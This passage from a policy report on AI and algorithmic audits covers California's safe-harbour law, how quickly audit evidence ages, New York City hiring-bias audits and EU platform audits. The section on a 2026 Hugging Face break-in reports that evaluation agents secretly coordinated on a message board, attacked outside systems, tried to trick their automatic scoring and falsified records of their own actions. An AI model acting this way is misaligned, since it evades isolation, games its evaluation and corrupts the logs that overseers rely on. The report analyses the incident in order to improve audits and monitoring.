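Fathom, the bill's sponsor, praised it for combining "legal risk mitigation" with business incentives. Opponents included groups that rarely agree, such as the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent people suing companies.

In July, the bill's author agreed to an amendment with much weaker wording, which is now in the law. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", according to the final text on GovBuddy. Norvale could show the court its audit, but the hospital could argue that the audit was superficial, or that the auditor had warned Norvale about the weakness the criminals used. The clause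 covers only audits done to a standard California has identified. It refers to the fact of an audit rather than its result, so courts will have to decide how much weight a passing result adds.

The best argument for a safe harbour is that it would encourage companies to undergo audits that no law requires. The main objection is that it rewards companies for passing as cheaply as they can. A simple calculation shows how both can be right.

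Suppose Norvale has a 2% chance each year of an incident that would cost it $200 million in damages. A quick audit costs $0.3 million and finds nothing. A thorough one costs $1 million and finds a weakness. Repairing it costs Norvale almost nothing and cuts the yearly chance of an incident to 1.4%. Norvale would pass either audit, and the safe harbour would halve the damages it could expect to pay.

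| Norvale's expected yearly cost | No audit | Quick audit | Thorough audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a safe harbour | $4.0 million | $4.3 million | **$3.8 million** |
| With a safe harbour for any pass | $4.0 million | **$2.3 million** | $2.4 million |

The thorough audit is Norvale's cheapest option without the safe harbour, but the safe harbour makes the quick audit cheaper, and the risk of an incident stays at 2%. If the thorough audit had reduced the risk only to 1.6%, its total cost without a safe harbour would have been $4.2 million, and Norvale would have chosen no audit. The safe harbour would then have led Norvale to buy an audit, but still the quick one.

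A legislature could solve this by protecting only companies that passed a thorough audit. In the table, Norvale would then pay $2.4 million with the audit and $4.0 million without it. The protection should also lapse if the company withheld evidence from the auditor or substantially changed the model. But the hospital would still recover less after an incident, even though it had no say in the arrangement.

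A safe harbour is harder to justify in Illinois, where developers must have an audit anyway. In California, TechNet, a technology trade group, complained in January that the bill lacked "clear incentives". The final law offers developers little legal benefit for hiring an IVO.

### Comfort and the expectation gap

Desai gives the example of an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. This mistake is an instance of the expectation gap. California will publish a notice that its criteria are not a state endorsement of any AI system, but customers are more likely to see a badge on the developer's website than this notice on an agency's website.

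In 1993, the accounting researcher Brenda Porter divided the gap between what people expect of auditors and what auditors do into parts with different remedies. Some readers expect things no auditor could reasonably deliver, such as a promise that a model will never help a criminal, and clearer reports can correct this. Other expectations are reasonable but go beyond what audit standards require, so the standards should change. For example, customers might expect the auditor to examine models the company uses internally. Finally, auditors may fail to do work the standards already require, which calls for inspection and discipline. Audit firms have an interest in blaming the gap on unreasonable expectations, because that puts the readers at fault.

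In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that audits in Britain had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities with little proof that they improved anything. Auditors found it hard to measure good teaching or good care directly, so they checked whether the organisation had a system for managing quality. Organisations responded by building systems that were easy to audit. Power called such audits "rituals of verification", and noted that when an audit failed, people usually demanded more auditing.

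Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu raised a similar worry about AI in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), a paper for the German Marshall Fund. They warned that a weak audit can make a harmful system look responsible, much as greenwashing does for a polluter. They wanted audit rules to specify who does the audit, what it covers, and which standards and methods the auditor uses.

If these critics are right, a bad audit can be worse than none. A bank that has no audit report might test Norvale's model itself before giving it access to customer accounts. If it has a clean report, it may feel safer and skip a test that might have caught what the audit missed.

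The best reply to Power comes from Gujarat, where the old pollution audits were almost exactly what he described but became much more accurate under the researchers' new rules. The old audits were empty because of how they were designed, so better rules could fix them. Without audits, many customers would also rely on the AI developer's own assurances, as they mostly do now.

This reply is much less convincing for claims that a second auditor can't recheck, such as the claim that a risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Power's criticism still applies to those. If every developer received a clean opinion for several years, that would be a good reason to recheck some audits, although all the developers might have behaved well.

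### How quickly the evidence ages

A finding that Norvale followed its framework in 2028 remains true, but over time it becomes weaker evidence about the model Norvale currently sells.

Anthropic's two strongest model lines show how fast an audit report can go out of date. Its 2026 models included Fable 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2, and Mythos 5 and 5.2. Suppose Norvale also releases about five models a year, or one every ten weeks. If its auditor finishes work on 2028 at the end of March 2029 and Norvale publishes the report a month later, one or two newer models will already be out. Just before the next report appears in April 2030, the latest public audit will not cover the six or seven most recent models.

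Findings about the company's processes usually last longer. If the auditor saw in 2028 that engineers couldn't bypass the release committee, that finding is probably still informative a year later, unless Norvale has reorganised.

Illinois requires some information more often than once a year. A large developer must publish risk summaries for new or substantially modified frontier models, though it decides in its own framework how much change counts as substantial. It must also normally send the state a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The developer prepares both kinds of summary itself, and neither triggers a new audit.

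### Testing more often

The simplest remedy is a shorter interval. Desai welcomes the quarterly retesting under AIUC-1 because the risks keep changing. For a company that replaces its model every ten weeks, the interval makes a large difference:

| Tests of the current model | Chance that Norvale replaces a model before anyone tests it |
|---|---|
| Once a year | 81% |
| Twice a year | 62% |
| Every quarter | 23% |
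| Every month | 0% |

The calculation assumes that tests are evenly spaced and timed independently of release dates. With quarterly tests, a model that lasts 70 days has a 70/91 chance of being tested, and so a 23% chance of never being tested. An annual auditor can still review the records of every release afterwards, but by then customers will have used some of those models for months.

Another approach is to require a new check after certain events, much as a change control plan does for a medical device. For Norvale, these could include a new frontier model, permission for a model to use more powerful tools, the removal of a safeguard or a serious incident. A full audit each time would be impractical, because an AAL-2 audit takes months and Norvale's next model would arrive in ten weeks. Auditors could check only what had changed, but they might then miss how several changes work together,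 which the 737 MAX's reviewers never properly assessed. A short check after each trigger and a full audit once a year would be a reasonable compromise.

Continuous monitoring, which Brundage and colleagues expect at AAL-3, would leave the smallest gap. Software could alert the auditor if Norvale started an undeclared training run or if an agent left its permitted environment. Someone independent would have to read the alerts and have the authority to act on them. The auditor would also have to test the monitoring system, because an absence of alerts could mean either that the model is safe or that the system is broken.

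### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research investigated, with three people working at OpenAI for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately shared an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the evaluation's automatic scoring worked, so that they could trick it.

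The weakness was that agents meant to be isolated could communicate with each other and reach outside systems. The investigators didn't assess which audits might have found this beforehand, so the answers below are analysis made in hindsight.

| Check | Could it have flagged the weakness before July? |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | Unlikely, because the certifier looks for a process for managing risk and needn't try to break the isolation |
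| Quarterly AIUC-1 tests | Unlikely, because they cover an agent that a vendor submits, not the vendor's internal evaluations |
| Outside tests of a public model | Perhaps a hint, but an unreleased model did most of the damage |
| An Illinois-style audit | Only if the framework made a definite promise about isolating agents and the auditor tested it |
| A security test of the evaluation environment | Yes, and this probably had the best chance |
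| Continuous monitoring of training and internal use | Yes, if somebody had acted on the alerts |

Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. An auditor who examined only that model could have worked carefully and still missed the internal model behind most of the attack. A security test had a further advantage, because human testers could have tried to get out of the environment themselves, without having to predict what the agents would try to do or worry about whether a model had detected the test. But OpenAI presumably had many environments, and an auditor with limited time might have picked another one.

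The timing of an audit would also have mattered. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, which left 37 to 67 days to notice before 7 July, depending on when in May this began. A yearly check on a random date would have had a 10% to 18% chance of falling in that period, and a quarterly check a 41% to 74% chance. The auditor would still have had to read training records, which many evaluators never see. Continuous monitoring could have detected the activity in May.

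The investigation could only record what had happened, but it was still valuable because OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately falsified part of the record of their own actions, which is a problem for any auditor who relies on logs. The examples the investigators saw were easy to spot, and they found no sign that agents had altered the original records behind the transcripts. Auditors should still get logs from a system that the agents can't write to.

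By agreement with OpenAI, the investigation didn't cover how well the company's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went or whether the planned repairs were adequate. These are the questions a board committee or regulator would most need answered. The investigators stated these limits clearly, but a reader who took the report as independent approval of the repairs would still be making the mistake Desai describes.

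METR has called for AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated more deeply, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These investigations would look for the cause in how the company trained and used the model. Aviation already handles incidents this way, but its investigators don't need the manufacturer's agreement on which questions to ask.

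## Two audit mandates with a record: hiring software in New York City and online platforms in the EU

New York City has enforced yearly bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023, and the EU has required yearly audits of the largest online platforms since August 2023. New York's law sets an exact measure of bias, but employers mostly decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and researchers have found few audits. The EU names the platforms that must hire an auditor, but the platforms' duties are so broad that two auditors can give identical opinions based on different tests.

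### The impact ratio

New York's Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or sorts people who apply for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool.

The main result is the impact ratio. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines it as one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If the software advances 45% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is:

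30% / 45% ≈ 0.67

The auditor repeats this for each racial and ethnic group, and for combinations such as Asian women. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that this "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal standard for discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't adopt it or set any other pass mark. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, and the employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool. The department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law requires no action on a bad result, although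 laws against discrimination still apply. Because the law sets no criterion for an acceptable result, a New York bias audit is closer to a published evaluation than to an accountant's audit.

### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio compares groups, so it doesn't measure whether the software picks good employees. A tool that chose people at random would have a ratio close to 1 in any large pool of applicants. The required calculations also leave out age and disability.

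For tools that give scores, the median may be far from the employer's cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 and 16 of them are men, it selects 16% of the men and 4% of the women. The ratio at the real cut-off is 0.25, but the audit doesn't have to report it.

The ratio is unstable for small groups. In another of the city's examples, software selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. An auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and these women make up less than 1%. The auditor could therefore leave out the only ratio below 0.8 in the example. The published summary would still have to give the group's size and selection rate, so a careful reader could work out the ratio.

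Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the rules forbid auditors to guess. Suppose software selects 45% of men and 81 of 200 women (40.5%), which gives a ratio of 0.9, and 50 more applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them, the true rate for women would be 81/250, or 32.4%, and the ratio would be 0.72. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.16. Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to published audits, 83% of which lacked race or sex data for some applicants. They found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They concede that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, and under a milder assumption, 28% of the ratios could be below 0.8.

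Employers using the same software can pool their data for an audit. An employer's own records may then be a tiny part of the total, and the other companies may be hiring for different jobs. If there is too little real data, the auditor can use test data, for which the city has set no requirements. At least one audit generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so its results could not show how the real tool treats them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* observes that the rules also let auditors decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

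### 391 employers and 18 audits

In the autumn of 2023, 155 student investigators at Cornell University checked 391 employers for audits, searching as a job seeker might and spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants (Wright and colleagues, 2024, *Null Compliance*). Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

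It would be easy to conclude that about 95% of these employers were breaking the law, but the study can't show that. An employer without a visible audit might:

- use no such software
- not know about the law
- have decided that the law doesn't cover its software
- still be looking for an auditor
- have an audit and be withholding it
- notify applicants by post or email instead of online
- have posted the documents somewhere hard to find

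Some of these would be violations and others wouldn't, and an outsider can't tell which applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

The third possibility is probably common, because the city's definition depends on how an employer uses the software. The law applies if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a résumé scorer's output 50% of the weight in its decision needs an audit, while one that gives the same software's output 30% and an interview 40% doesn't. Applicants can't see these weights. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One of the others used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City.

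Employers also have a reason to hide a bad result. A published ratio of 0.67 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. The maximum fine for not publishing is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination case can cost much more. In a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

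This may help explain why only nine of the 386 published ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, even though auditors in the companion study said many tools on the market fall short of that level.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found that 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. This figure is higher than the first study's 2.3% (9 of 386) partly because it counts audits rather than ratios, and each audit reports many ratios. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being low, an audit with 20 ratios would have a 37% chance of including at least one low ratio. The later sample is also larger and covers more tools. Neither sample can show how biased the city's hiring software is, because employers decided which results to publish.

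Even the published audits were hard to use. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding and extracting them, partly because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers posted each new audit over the old one, erasing the earlier result. The researchers found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 audits from 2023. The law requires employers to state when they began using a tool, but the researchers couldn't find this date in 86% of the audits.

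### One violation or seventeen

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

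The 17 are potential violations, and one company may account for several. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication. They also note that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified as publishing audits. The comparison therefore leaves out employers that published no audit, which may include the worst offenders.

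The department had mostly waited for complaints, and it received very few. Applicants who don't know that software rejected them are unlikely to complain, and those who suspected it had trouble reaching the right office. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 helpline with complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department, and one test caller was told to complain to the employer they were accusing.

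Wright and colleagues partly blamed the law, which they read as giving the department no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller found instead that the department could look for violations itself but rarely did. The department also had a workbook for reviewing audits and could consult the city's technology office, but it hadn't done so for these 32 companies. It might therefore have caught many of the problems by making better use of the resources it already had.

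The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to create a process for finding violations without complaints, to research why complaints were so rare, or to fully investigate the potential violations in the Comptroller's audit. Its refusal to research the lack of complaints makes it harder to accept that non-compliance isn't widespread. Timko and Schmidt expect enforcement to become more structured, but they write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and gains if employers take the law more seriously.

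The department's approach has since become more aggressive. Sam Levine, who led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became commissioner in 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff. The city's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. It also describes the department as busy with personalised pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions, so the new staff will have to divide their time between these and Local Law 144.

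### Audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designates these services publicly, so anyone can see which companies must be audited. It named the first 19 in April 2023, and their first audit reports came out in late 2024.

Article 37 of the DSA requires each designated service to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must assess compliance with all the service's DSA obligations to "a reasonable level of assurance", as *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes, so a limited assurance review isn't enough. The obligations range from fairly specific ones, such as keeping a searchable archive of advertisements, to very broad ones, such as reducing the risks the platform poses to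 elections and public health.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the details. The platform must check that its auditor is capable and independent, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*. The auditor has a right to access relevant data and premises and to get answers from the platform. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), which describes a draft of the rules, says the auditor plans the work by assessing inherent, control and detection risks, as financial auditors do.

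The auditor reaches a conclusion on each obligation and an overall opinion. There are three possible results, which a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, explains:

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Positive | The platform complied |
| Positive with comments | The platform complied, but the auditor has remarks or suggests improvements |
| Negative | The platform didn't comply |

If the auditor can't reach a conclusion on some point, the report must explain why. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that breaks one minor rule gets the same overall result as a platform that breaks twenty serious ones. Readers need to look at the conclusions for each obligation to tell the two apart.

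Article 37, as reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), requires the auditor to recommend specific measures and a timetable if the opinion is not positive. The platform then has one month to set out what it will do. It may reject a recommendation, but it must give reasons and describe any alternative. Illinois requires no such response from AI developers. The platform must publish the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the report. It may remove confidential material from the public version, but the Commission receives the full one.

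### Who did the audits

EY audited 10 of the first 19 services. The EY reports cited in *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) and *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) cover Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Snapchat, Apple's App Store and five Google services. KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Holistic AI, which had produced about a fifth of the New York bias audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, audited Wikipedia.

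Large accounting firms could evidently staff this work quickly, which is encouraging for AI audits. But EY also audits the financial accounts of Apple, Pinterest, Snap and the parent companies of Google and Facebook. The DSA bans auditors from selling related non-audit services to the platforms they audit in the year before or after the audit, and forbids fees that depend on the result. But it lets the same firm audit both the accounts and the platform. A partner who gives a platform a negative opinion might therefore worry about losing the much larger contract to audit the company's accounts.

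### Why the opinions are hard to compare

The DSA states many duties in terms it doesn't define. For example, platforms must handle reports of illegal content in a "timely" manner, but the DSA sets no specific deadline. Under the delegated regulation, the platform tells the auditor which benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor may comment on them.

Suppose one platform aims to decide 95% of reports within 24 hours, and another aims for 90% within a week. If both meet their targets and their auditors consider the targets acceptable, both can receive a positive conclusion. Someone comparing only the conclusions wouldn't know that users of the second platform may wait days longer for it to remove a threat. The same problem arises when AI developers are audited against frameworks they wrote themselves, although a platform's auditor can at least start from a duty set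 by law.

Auditors can also test the same duty in different ways. *Beyond the Checkbox* examines EY's reports on Facebook and Instagram alongside KPMG's on TikTok. One duty it covers is offering users a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. An auditor could confirm that the setting exists and read the company's description of how it works, but could then miss a setting that does nothing. A stronger test would use two accounts with the setting switched on, have one watch only football videos and the other only cooking videos, and check whether their feeds diverge. The paper argues for more algorithmic auditing, which would test what the systems do as well as how companies describe them.

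*Doing Audits Right?* focuses on sampling and on legal analysis of the sampled content. An auditor needs both to check how well a platform removes illegal posts, because someone has to decide which posts are illegal. If one post in 1,000 is illegal, a random sample of 3,000 will contain about three illegal posts, far too few to estimate what share the platform misses. The auditor could sample more heavily from posts that users have reported, but that would leave out illegal posts nobody reported. Two competent auditors could choose different sampling methods and get very different figures.

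Common benchmarks would make the audit opinions easier to compare. The Commission could set them for measurable duties, such as response times, after seeing what several platforms achieve. A benchmark for reducing risks to elections would be much harder to set.

### The decision against X

On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine for breaking the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) and *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (European Audiovisual Observatory) describe three breaches. X's paid blue checkmark deceived users, its archive of advertisements wasn't transparent or reliably accessible, and it obstructed researchers who wanted data. The DSA doesn't require platforms to verify users, as *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (UKE, 2025) notes, but the Commission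 found the checkmark misleading because it didn't confirm who owned an account.

An auditor could have tested for all three problems without white-box access or a large sample:

| Breach | A simple test |
|---|---|
| Misleading checkmark | Buy one for an account under an invented name |
| Poor advertising archive | Place several advertisements and look for them in the archive |
| Obstructed researchers | Apply for data as a qualified researcher and record what happens |

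Annual audits should be good at finding failures like these, but the first audit came too late to start the case against X. The Commission opened formal proceedings in December 2023 and announced preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the first audit reports became public. The investigation took two years, according to Goodwin's *EC Issues First Non-Compliance Fine Under the DSA* (2025).

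The Commission can consider audit results, but it can also investigate without a negative audit opinion and find a breach despite a positive one. This limits the damage a lenient auditor can do, but it also means the DSA's enforcement record can't be credited to the audits. The Commission's decision on X gave the company 60 working days to say what it would do about the checkmark and 90 to address the other breaches, whereas an audit only produces recommendations, which a platform may reject if it gives reasons.

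### Missing audits in Illinois

The EU's better record of getting audits done owes something to numbers. Nineteen services, most of them belonging to very large companies, are easier to supervise than all the employers in New York City. But the laws also differ in ways that a legislature can choose:

| | New York City | EU platforms | Illinois AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies the coverage test? | The employer | The Commission, which publishes a list | The developer |
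| What does the auditor report? | Ratios, with no pass mark | Compliance with broad legal duties | Compliance with the safety section, mainly the developer's framework |
| Maximum penalty | $1,500 per violation per day | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Illinois, like the EU, has few companies to supervise, but its law could still lead to the null compliance seen in New York. Whether the law covers a company depends partly on training compute, which developers often keep secret. If a company with more than $500 million in revenue publishes no audit, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it broke the law or was exempt because it used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train each of its models.

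Illinois could require every AI developer above the revenue threshold to file a signed statement of whether it has trained a covered model, and publish the list. New York could ask large employers for a similar statement about hiring software. Companies could still lie, but a missing audit would be easy to notice, and proving a statement false would be easier than establishing how much weight an employer gave to a score.
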